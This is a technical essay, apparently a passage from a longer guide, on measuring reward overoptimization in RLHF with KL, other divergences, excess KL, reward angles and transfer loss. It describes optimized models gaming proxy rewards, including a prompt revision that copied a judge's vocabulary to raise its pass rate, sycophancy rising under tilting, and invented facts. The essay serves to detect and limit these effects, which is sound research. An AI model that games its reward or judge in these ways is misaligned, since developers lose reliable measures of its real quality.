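Suppose each response has three features: accuracy x₁, length x₂ and formality x₃. Under the base policy, the features are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, so a value of 1 is one standard deviation above the base average. The rewards are

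proxy reward = x₁ + x₂

gold reward = x₁ − 0.25 × x₂²

Both rewards increase with accuracy. The proxy reward also increases with response length, but the gold reward falls as length moves away from the base average in either direction. Formality affects neither reward.

Three methods shift the features' averages and leave their spread unchanged, with a growing as optimization continues:

- Method A shifts the averages by (a, a, 0). This is exponential tilting, because weighting responses by exp[(x₁ + x₂)/λ] raises the averages of x₁ and x₂ by 1/λ each.
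- Method B shifts them by (a, a, √6 × a), so it also makes responses more formal. This is the kind of change Gao and colleagues had in mind when they noted that KL can rise without affecting either reward.
- Method C shifts them by (a, 3a, 0), as might happen if training changes length more easily than accuracy.

Under A and B, the gain in gold reward is a − 0.25a², which peaks at a = 2. Under C, it is a − 2.25a², which peaks at a = 0.22.

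| At the peak | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in the averages | (2, 2, 0) | (2, 2, 4.9) | (0.22, 0.67, 0) |
| Gold gain | 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Proxy gain | 4 | 4 | 0.89 |
| KL (nats) | 4 | 16 | 0.25 |
| Chi-squared | 2,980 | 8 × 10¹³ | 0.64 |
| Total variation | 0.84 | 0.995 | 0.27 |
| Wasserstein | 2.83 | 5.66 | 0.70 |

The last four rows depend only on the length of the shift, L, which is the square root of the sum of its squared components:

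KL = L²/2

chi-squared = exp(L²) − 1

total variation = 2Φ(L/2) − 1

Wasserstein distance = L

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and the Wasserstein cost is the Euclidean distance between feature values. The optimal transport plan applies the same shift to every response, so its cost is L.

The f-divergences depend only on the shift's length L because the log probability ratio of a response is the sum of each feature times its shift, minus L²/2. Over the base policy's responses, that sum is normal with mean zero and variance L², whichever way the shift points, so the ratios have the same distribution for every direction. An f-divergence is an average of a function of these ratios, so it is also the same for every direction. Nielsen and Okamura (2022), in *On the f-divergences between densities of a multivariate location or scale family*, trace this result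 for normal distributions to a 1966 paper by Ali and Silvey and extend it to other symmetric families. Replacing KL with another f-divergence therefore gives no information about direction here. Real policies also change the spread of their responses, so different f-divergences can disagree, but they still depend only on the probability ratios of responses and not on their quality.

At a KL of 4 nats, each of the four distances is the same for all three methods, but the gold gains are 1 for A, 0.75 for B and −0.91 for C. A developer who chose this KL limit using A would lose little by applying it to B, but applying it to C would make C worse than the base policy. Applying B's limit of 16 nats to A would push A to a = 4, where its gold gain is zero.

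A and B peak at the same proxy gain, since it ignores formality. Proxy gain doesn't help with C, where stopping at a proxy gain of 4 gives a gold gain of −1.25, even worse than stopping at 4 nats.

### What a different cost or an ensemble would add

A Wasserstein distance can distinguish the methods if its cost function weights the features differently. If differences in formality have zero weight, A and B have the same distance at every a. If only length counts, the distances at 4 nats are 2 for A, 1 for B and 2.68 for C. These distances rank the methods in the same order as the harm done by the change in length. Choosing such a cost function requires knowing beforehand which feature the proxy gets wrong.

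Even knowing that would not align the peaks, because A's average length has moved by 2 at its peak and C's by only 0.67. C has moved less than A in both accuracy and length, so no measure that increases with movement in each feature can give the two peaks the same value. Each method peaks when the harm from making responses slightly longer equals the benefit from the accompanying gain in accuracy. A gains one unit of accuracy for each unit of length, while C gains only a third of a unit, so C reaches that point much sooner.

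An ensemble of reward models could distinguish the methods without anyone specifying the harmful feature. Suppose the models agree about accuracy but give length different weights that average 1. Their disagreement about a response is then proportional to x₂². At 4 nats, average disagreement is 5 times the base policy's level for A, 2 times for B and 8.2 times for C. If every model gave length the same weight, disagreement would not change under any of the methods. If the models disagreed only about formality, disagreement would rise sevenfold for B and stay constant for C, so the ensemble would wrongly flag B instead of C.

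### Splitting KL into necessary and excess movement

A developer can separate B's extra movement from the movement that raised its proxy reward. For any policy, take the exponentially tilted policy with the same mean proxy reward. Then, for each response,

log [policy ÷ base] = log [policy ÷ tilted] + log [tilted ÷ base]

Averaging over the policy's responses turns the left side into the policy's KL from the base policy, and the first term on the right into its KL from the tilted policy. The remaining term equals the proxy reward divided by λ, minus a constant. Its average depends only on the mean proxy reward, which is the same for both policies, so it must equal the tilted policy's own KL from the base policy. Therefore

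KL of the policy = KL of the tilted policy + KL of the policy from the tilted policy

The last term is the excess KL. It can't be negative, so the tilted policy reaches its mean proxy reward with the least possible KL. The split also holds for averages over many prompts if the tilted policy uses the same λ for every prompt.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a closely related identity for the KL-penalized objective used in RLHF. A policy falls short of that objective's maximum by exactly λ times its KL from the tilted policy for that λ. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the same algebra to prove that the tilted policy is the only optimum. If PPO fully optimized this objective, its excess KL would be zero. But a policy with zero excess KL may not have reached the optimum, because it could be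 a tilted policy with a weaker tilt.

In the three-feature example, a proxy gain of G requires a KL of at least G²/4.

| At the peak | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least KL for the same proxy gain | 4 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Excess KL | 0 | 12 | 0.05 |
| Total KL | 4 | 16 | 0.25 |

Excess KL measures wasted movement, so its size doesn't show how much harm a method does. Method B's excess of 12 nats comes entirely from formality and does no harm. C's excess is tiny, but it reflects a shift from accuracy to length that reduces the gold gain. At C's peak proxy gain of 0.89, tilting would have raised accuracy and length by 0.44 each, for a gold gain of 0.40. C instead raised accuracy by 0.22 and length by 0.67, for a gold gain of only 0.11.

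Reporting proxy gain and excess KL together would not solve this. The mirror image of C, a shift of (0.67, 0.22, 0), has the same proxy gain, total KL and excess KL as C at its peak, but its gold gain is 0.65. Excess KL measures only how far the policy is from the tilted one, not whether the difference favours accuracy or length.

Earlier results are consistent with this. In the example with normal proxy scores and a curved gold reward, best-of-100 had an excess of about 0.5 nats over tilting but a higher gold gain. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs, a KL penalty raised proxy reward at a given KL, so it must have reduced the excess, but it did not raise gold reward.

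To estimate excess KL, a developer needs the tilted policy's curve of proxy reward against KL. The reweighting method that Aouad and colleagues used provides it without training. With their 8,192 base-policy responses per prompt, response i gets a weight of

wᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ/λ) ÷ sum of exp(score/λ) over all 8,192 responses

The tilted policy's mean proxy reward is the weighted average of the scores, and its KL on this pool is log 8,192 plus the sum of wᵢ log wᵢ. Repeating the calculation for many values of λ traces the curve. The excess is the trained policy's KL minus the curve's KL at the same proxy reward.

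This works only for moderate amounts of optimization. The pool's KL cannot exceed log 8,192, or 9.0 nats, and the estimate becomes unreliable well before that. If the scores are normally distributed, the 8,192 responses are equivalent to only about 20 direct samples from the tilted policy at 3 nats, and about 3 at 4 nats. PPO policies often gain more proxy reward than the pool can represent. If the base scores are close to normal, the developer can instead use z²/2 as the minimum KL needed to gain z standard deviations. A policy that gained 3 standard deviations at 20 nats would then have an excess of about 15.5 nats, but this assumes the normal approximation holds far into the tail.

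### The angle between proxy and true reward

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) explains overoptimization through the directions in which the two rewards increase. It represents each policy by its occupancy measure, a list with one entry for each action in each situation. A policy's total reward is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by its reward, so every reward function has a direction in which the total rises fastest.

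Policies cannot produce every list of numbers, because frequencies can't be negative and must be consistent with how the environment works. The possible lists form a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners correspond to policies that never randomize. Karwowski and colleagues measure the angle between the proxy and true rewards after removing any parts of them that no change of policy could affect. An angle of zero means both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

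Inside the polytope, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to move straight in its direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90°, this also raises the true reward. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the polytope and can only slide along it. Sliding along the face can still raise the proxy, but it may lower the true reward.

Suppose a model chooses among three answers, with these rewards:

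| | Bad answer | Good answer | Flashy answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The angle between the two rewards is 65°. The model starts by giving each answer a third of the time. Moving straight in the proxy's direction takes probability from the bad answer and gives it to the good and flashy answers. When the bad answer's probability reaches zero, the good answer's probability, and so the true reward, has risen from 0.33 to 0.47. After that, the model can raise the proxy only by replacing good answers with flashy ones, which lowers the true reward, eventually to zero.

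In this account, the decline always begins at a boundary because both rewards are linear in the occupancy measure. The three-feature example has no visible boundary because it tracks average features instead of the probabilities of individual responses, and gold reward is not linear in those averages.

The geometry also leads to a stopping rule. If the true reward could be at any angle up to θ from the proxy, a move is safe only when its own angle from the proxy is at most 90° − θ. Beyond that, some possible true reward would fall. Karwowski and colleagues show that this is equivalent to stopping when

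proxy gain of the next move ÷ distance moved < sin θ × steepness of the proxy

where distance is Euclidean distance between occupancy measures and steepness is the proxy gain per unit of distance in the best direction. In the three-answer example, sin θ is 0.91. The first part of the path achieves the full steepness, while the second achieves only 9% of it, so the rule stops exactly at the peak. The rule combines two quantities that the earlier axes used separately, proxy gain and distance, and their ratio provides information about direction that neither has alone.

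Karwowski and colleagues tested the account in small simulated environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated problems. They created proxies at different angles by gradually mixing one random reward function into another. They tracked true reward against the strength of optimization, which they increased by making the policy less random. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,000 experiments. The stopping rule prevented every fall, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was small.

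These losses arise because the rule stops as soon as any possible true reward would fall, even if most would still rise. The rule also requires an upper limit on the angle, and the guarantee fails if the developer sets this limit too low. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from expert judgements. Applying the rule to a language model would be harder, because the model's occupancy measure has an entry for every possible text.

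The correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues use to define a reasonable proxy is also the cosine of an angle between the proxy and gold rewards, with each response weighted by its probability under the base policy. In the three-feature example, the correlation is two thirds, so the angle is 48°. All three methods share that angle because they use the same proxy and gold rewards, yet C peaks far earlier than A and B. The angle describes only the proxy, so a developer also has to find out how the policy moved.

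### Plots that show direction

The simplest addition to a KL plot is a plot of gold reward against proxy reward. In the example, A and B follow the same curve, while C's curve runs below theirs from the start. Together, the two plots show that A and B differ only in movement that affects neither reward, whereas C gains less gold reward for the same gain in proxy reward.

A scatter plot of individual responses provides more detail. Laidlaw and colleagues plot proxy against true reward for actions taken by the base policy, where the two are correlated, and again for the optimized policy, where the correlation has broken down. Under exponential tilting, gold reward rises with the strength of the tilt at a rate proportional to its covariance with proxy reward among the current policy's responses to the same prompt. At the peak of gold reward, the correlation is therefore zero if there is a single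 prompt, and the covariances average to zero if there are several.

A developer could use this as a check by having people rate a few hundred of the current policy's responses, with several responses to each prompt. The check can fail for methods that don't follow the tilted path. Under C, the correlation is still 0.42 at the peak and doesn't reach zero until gold reward is 0.33 below the base policy's level.

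A developer can track features such as average length, the share of responses with lists and the rate of refusals without gold labels. The change in each feature at each checkpoint can be expressed in standard deviations under the base policy, then compared with the change that tilting would produce at the same proxy gain, which is computed from the same weights as the excess KL curve. At B's peak, formality has risen by 4.9 standard deviations, while tilting would not have changed it. At C's peak, length has risen by 0.67 and accuracy by 0.22, while tilting would have raised both by 0.44. These differences show where the excess KL went, but a person still has to judge whether they are harmful.

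Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give formulas for these predicted changes. Under tilting or best-of-n, the change in any feature's average equals the covariance, over the base policy's responses, between the feature and the factor by which the method reweights each response. They apply this to sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a false belief that the user has expressed or implied. Under weak tilting, sycophancy increases if responses that agree with the false belief have a higher average proxy reward than responses that correct it. In their experiments, such reward gaps were common and predicted the direction of the change in behaviour.

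The direction can reverse as optimization gets stronger. Suppose the base policy agrees with a false belief 20% of the time. Every correcting response scores 1, while 99% of agreeing responses score 0 and the remaining 1% score 10. Weak tilting with λ = 10 reduces agreement to 19%, because correcting responses score higher on average. Stronger tilting with λ = 1 raises agreement to 95%, because the few agreeing responses that score 10 now receive most of the probability. The feature plot should therefore cover the whole sweep, not just the first few checkpoints.

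Optimization can also change features that nobody thinks to measure. *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) found that RLHF replaced emotionally charged wording in summaries with neutral paraphrases, a change that neither KL nor average length would identify. The paper attributes about 82% of the negative pressure on emotional words to the KL penalty. This is surprising, because the penalty on its own pulls the policy back towards the base policy, so it can't explain summaries that are more neutral than the base policy's.

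Separate curves for each type of failure prevent one change from hiding another. If refusals of harmless requests fall from 10% to 4% while invented facts rise from zero to 6%, the total failure rate stays at 10%. Two curves would show that invented facts are increasing. The failure labels can come from people or from a language model, as in the *InfoRM* experiments.

A simulation in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) shows how easily general drift can hide a new failure. The base policy's responses follow a standard normal distribution, and the optimized policy draws 5% of its responses from a new cluster 6 standard deviations away. The remaining responses drift harmlessly by a varying amount.

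| Harmless drift (standard deviations) | KL without the new cluster | KL with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.043 | 0.745 | 1,614% |
| 1.0 | 0.477 | 1.161 | 143% |
| 2.0 | 2.000 | 2.624 | 31% |

The cluster accounts for most of the KL when there is little drift, but adds only 31% when there is more. A developer who doesn't know what the KL would be without the cluster could easily mistake that increase for further harmless movement. Forward KL, which averages over the base policy's responses, is even less informative because it rises by only 3%.

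A histogram of the log probability ratios would make the cluster much easier to find. At the largest drift, responses in the cluster have an average log ratio of about 15, compared with about 2 for the others. A developer could then read the responses with the highest ratios and decide whether they are a failure that needs its own curve.

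## How to choose, test and report an axis

The right axis depends on what the plot is for. A researcher can choose one in six steps:

1. State the decision that the plot will inform.
2. List what differs between the runs: the method, the proxy, the base policy or the task.
3. Pick a main axis, and a companion axis that can expose its weakness.
4. Log the data for every candidate axis at each checkpoint.
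5. Test whether the main axis makes the runs comparable.
6. Report the axis in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it.

### The decision and the differences between runs

A researcher who uses the plot to compare methods has to decide what to hold equal. Neupane and colleagues compared their image generators on diversity at a fixed reward of 0.38 and on reward at a fixed diversity of 1.285. These comparisons test different parts of the trade-off, so leading in both is stronger evidence for a method than leading in one.

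The list of differences should include the proxy's size and the preference data used to train it. Aouad and colleagues point out that earlier researchers often took the proxy as given, without asking how much divergence that data could support.

A new proxy can make an old stopping value useless. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example with five possible responses and two proxies. One proxy overrates rare responses and the other overrates a common one:

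| Response | Base probability | True reward | Rare-error proxy | Common-error proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With the rare-error proxy, best-of-n raises true reward from 0.31 to a peak of 0.68 at n = 8. This peak is at 1.11 nats and a proxy gain of 0.48, calculated from the table. Exponential tilting peaks nearby, at 1.16 nats and a proxy gain of 0.49, so either axis would work for comparing these two methods.

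With the common-error proxy, true reward falls from the start, but neither limit would stop the optimization. The base policy gives response 1 half the time, so a policy that always gives it has a KL of only log 2, or 0.69 nats, and a proxy gain of 0.15. A developer who carried over either limit could end up with a true reward of zero.

Some methods change the prompt instead of the model's weights. Wahi describes a prompt revision in a production system that raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, without making the system more precise at identifying defects. The number of edits would be a poor axis here, because one added line can change behaviour much more than a long addition does. The KL divergence between responses under the old and new prompts measures the change in behaviour directly.

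### Choosing a main axis and a companion

| Situation | Main axis | Companion axis | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a fixed training recipe | Training steps | KL | KL at a given step differs from earlier runs |
| Same method and proxy, but a different learning rate or policy size | KL | Proxy gain | Runs with equal KL have different proxy gains |
| Best-of-n against RL, with the same proxy | Proxy gain | Excess KL | Length or another feature differs at equal proxy gain |
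| Different proxies | Recalibrated proxy gain | Ensemble disagreement | A run never reaches the old stopping value |
| Rare responses that could be dangerous | Rényi divergence of order 1.5 | Largest log probability ratios | One response supplies most of the estimate |
| Agents that take many actions | Divergence between occupancy measures | KL summed over the whole run | Time spent in some state changes sharply at a small KL |
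| Prompt revision against training | Proxy gain | KL from responses under the original prompt | The proxy rises but an independent check does not |
| Preserving earlier abilities | KL | Scores on earlier tasks | A score falls while KL barely changes |
| Getting the most from a compute budget | Compute | Proxy gain | Longer responses account for much of the compute |

The companion axis should fail in different circumstances from the main one. For example, KL and proxy gain can each detect changes that the other misses, but KL and its square root make a poor pair because they contain the same information.

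The recommendation for different proxies is the weakest in the table, because recalibration and ensembles can both miss a proxy's errors. A developer who changes the proxy should collect some new human ratings before relying on an old limit.

### What to log

A developer who saves the right data can compute most of these axes after the run. At each checkpoint, the log should contain the step count, the number of responses generated so far and the compute used. It should also contain a set of responses to the same held-out prompts, with every reward model's score for each response and each token's log-probability under the current and base policies. The developer can compute features such as length from the saved text. Token-level Wasserstein distances also need the probabilities of tokens the policy didn't choose, which the developer can compute later if the checkpoint itself is saved. Estimating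 excess KL also requires one large set of scored responses from the base policy.

The choice of KL estimator can matter as much as the number of samples. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compares several estimators on a GPT-2 model trained to write positive film reviews. It uses 512 prompts and repeats each estimate many times to measure the standard deviation.

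| Estimator | One response per prompt | Ten responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Log ratio of the sampled tokens | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Exact KL at each token position | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |
| Log ratio with a common correction | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |

The exact-position estimator still samples whole responses, but at each position it compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, not just the one the policy chose. Its estimates are never negative, and it adds little computation because the models already produce those probabilities.

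The correction in the last row adds to each log ratio the base probability divided by the optimized probability, minus 1. Many RLHF libraries use it because it prevents negative estimates. But the added ratio becomes very large when training has made a response much rarer, which explains the large spread. The correction averages zero in theory, and Amini and colleagues attribute the low mean to numerical errors.

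The estimator used in the training penalty is a separate choice. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found in *A Comedy of Estimators* that penalties with biased gradients could make training unstable, while those with unbiased gradients gave better results on both the training task and other tasks. Two runs with the same nominal penalty may therefore differ because they use different estimators.

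### Why the spread of peak positions is a poor test

Comparing where methods peak is an unreliable way to test an axis, because the spread between the peaks depends on the axis's scale. In the three-feature example, method A peaks at 4 nats and method B at 16, a factor of four apart. For the same policies and gold rewards, plotting the square root of KL reduces the factor to 2, and plotting log(1 + KL) reduces it to 1.76. Multiplying KL by 1,000 before taking the log reduces it to 1.17.

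The earlier comparison of nine methods' peaks has this weakness too, because taking the square root of KL narrowed the spread of the peaks but made KL no more useful for deciding when to stop.

Distance from the best stopping point along the axis is also a poor guide to how much gold reward is lost. If the gold curve is flat near its peak, stopping at twice the best value may lose very little, whereas on a steep curve a small error can lose a lot.

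### Transfer loss

A better test measures the gold reward that a developer would lose by carrying a stopping value from one method to another:

transfer loss = a method's highest gold reward − its gold reward at the other method's peak value

Relabelling the axis can't change this comparison. If we replace KL with its logarithm, A's peak moves from 4 to log 4, but the B policy at log 4 is still the one with a KL of 4 nats and a gold reward of 0.75. The same holds for any increasing function applied to both methods.

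Transfer loss is a new proposal, but it is a form of regret, a common idea in decision theory. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) defines a similar quantity for language-model agents that acquire tools one at a time. Its regret is the best payoff available at any stopping depth minus the payoff at the depth the agent chose. The paper proves that this regret is a sum over the agent's wrong decisions to stop or continue, each weighted by the payoff at stake, so a mistake adds little to the regret when stopping and continuing are almost equally good.

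A simulation in *Critical-State RL* (2026) shows that this loss can be small. True reward peaked at 0.565 with a KL of 0.040. Stopping when the proxy no longer seemed to improve gave an average KL of 0.064, 60% higher than at the peak, and an average true reward of 0.547, only about 3% lower. Both papers study stopping within one procedure, while transfer loss measures the effect of applying one method's stopping value to another.

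Here is the loss for every pair of methods in the three-feature example:

| Stopping value from | Applied to | Loss on a KL axis | Loss on a proxy-gain axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.25 | 0 |
| A | C | 1.02 | 1.36 |
| B | A | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | C | 5.52 | 1.36 |
| C | A | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| C | B | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Proxy gain is the better axis for A and B, which differ only in how much KL they accumulate through irrelevant changes in formality. Neither KL nor proxy gain works for C, which moves in a different direction.

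The loss also depends on which method supplies the stopping value. On a KL axis, stopping B at A's value loses only 0.25, but stopping A at B's value loses A's entire gain. A developer unsure which of two values to use should usually take the lower one. Stopping too early can lose no more than the improvement at the peak, as long as gold reward doesn't fall below its starting level before the peak, while stopping too late can lose much more.

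In real experiments, noise inflates the loss. The highest of many noisy gold scores is usually partly due to luck, so the loss would average above zero even on a perfect axis. Researchers can reduce this bias by using half of the prompts to locate the peaks and the other half to measure the loss. They should also calculate the loss between runs of one method that differ only in random seed, to see how much of the loss is noise.

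A transfer loss may be low only because the gold curves are flat. Comparing it with the loss from continuing to the end of the sweep shows whether the axis helped. If a method never reaches the other method's stopping value, the researcher should use its last checkpoint and say so, because the rule would never have stopped the run.

### Comparing distances as predictors of forgetting

Transfer loss tests only the stopping points. A researcher can compare methods anywhere on a plot only if the methods' whole curves coincide. The best template for testing this comes from research on forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model learns a new task. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a measure that would predict forgetting regardless of the training method.

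In the main test, the researchers trained a small neural network on two image tasks, judging whether a handwritten digit was odd or even and recognizing items of clothing, then trained it further on the digit task alone. They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on clothing. The network answered the digit task by naming a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an even image. Many different policies could therefore be equally accurate, so the researchers could separate how far a policy moved from how well it did the task.

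They compared five training methods: RL with and without a KL penalty, and supervised training on three sets of correct labels. With 15 learning rates and other varied settings, they obtained about 500 results per method, including intermediate checkpoints. They then fitted quadratic curves to forgetting as a function of each candidate measure:

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL, averaged over the base policy's outputs | 0.96 |
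| Reverse KL, averaged over the trained policy's outputs | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Three measures of change in the weights | 0.34–0.58 |
| Two measures of change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |

Overoptimization plots normally use reverse KL, which did almost as well as forward KL here.

The researchers also tested the explanation by calculating which correct labels would require the least KL and training a network on them. That network forgot even less than the networks trained with RL, as predicted. This intervention is stronger evidence than the correlation alone, because it shows that supervised training can preserve abilities better than RL when its labels require less KL.

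The evidence from language models is weaker. The R² of 0.96 that Lambert cites is for the small image network, and R² was 0.71 for a 3-billion-parameter language model. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between KL and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets, which accounts for about 27% of the variation. It estimated KL from 100 examples, so measurement noise may partly explain the weaker relationship.

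*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that a KL penalty reduced forgetting in some settings but not others. When Llama 3.1 8B learned from synthetic news articles, its instruction-following score fell from 85 to 68 without the penalty and to 65 with it. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that limiting KL on the new task protects earlier abilities only when the new data are close enough to the old, which may explain the mixed results.

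Forgetting also differs from overoptimization. Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded correct answers, so their policies had no learned proxy whose errors they could exploit. Moving the policy mostly harms abilities that training no longer exercises, whereas gold reward first rises as the policy moves and then falls. KL could therefore predict forgetting well but predict the peak in gold reward poorly.

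Their design would still work for overoptimization, with gold reward in place of forgetting. I would change the fitting method, because a quadratic fit depends on the scale of the axis. For example, total variation might fit better after a transformation that spreads out the values near 1. A more flexible curve would largely remove this dependence on scale. Fitting the curve to all but one method and predicting the remaining method's gold reward would also directly test whether the axis carries over to new methods.

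### What to report

| Item | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the divergence | Whose responses supply the average | If a policy stops giving half of the base policy's responses, reverse KL can be 0.69 nats while forward KL is infinite |
| Unit of text | Per token or per response, with average lengths | At 0.01 nats per token, 200 tokens give 2 nats and 800 give 8 |
| Estimator | The formula, the number of responses per prompt and any clipping | Discarding extreme ratios can remove most of a chi-squared estimate |
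| Score normalization | The zero, the unit and any recalibration | The gap between proxy and gold reward depends on both scales, so the plot should show each reward separately |
| Prompts | Their number and source, and whether training used them | KL and reward vary between prompts, and training prompts can overstate the gain |
| Seeds | The number of policy and reward-model seeds, with a curve for each run | One failed run can disappear in an average |
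| Peak | Its position, its uncertainty and the spacing of checkpoints | A few widely spaced checkpoints can miss it |

The position of a peak is often much less certain than its height. Method A's gold reward stays within 0.05 of its maximum from 2.4 to 6.0 nats, so measurement errors of that size could make the peak appear almost anywhere in this range.

A researcher can estimate the uncertainty in the peak's position by resampling the prompts and the training seeds with replacement. All checkpoints and methods should use the same resampled prompts, so that an unusually easy prompt affects every curve. Finding the peak again in each of 1,000 samples gives a range of positions, and the middle 95% is a reasonable interval to report. With only two or three seeds, the interval will probably be too narrow, so the researcher should show the individual curves beside it. If gold reward is still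 rising at the last checkpoint, the plot gives only a lower limit on the peak's position.
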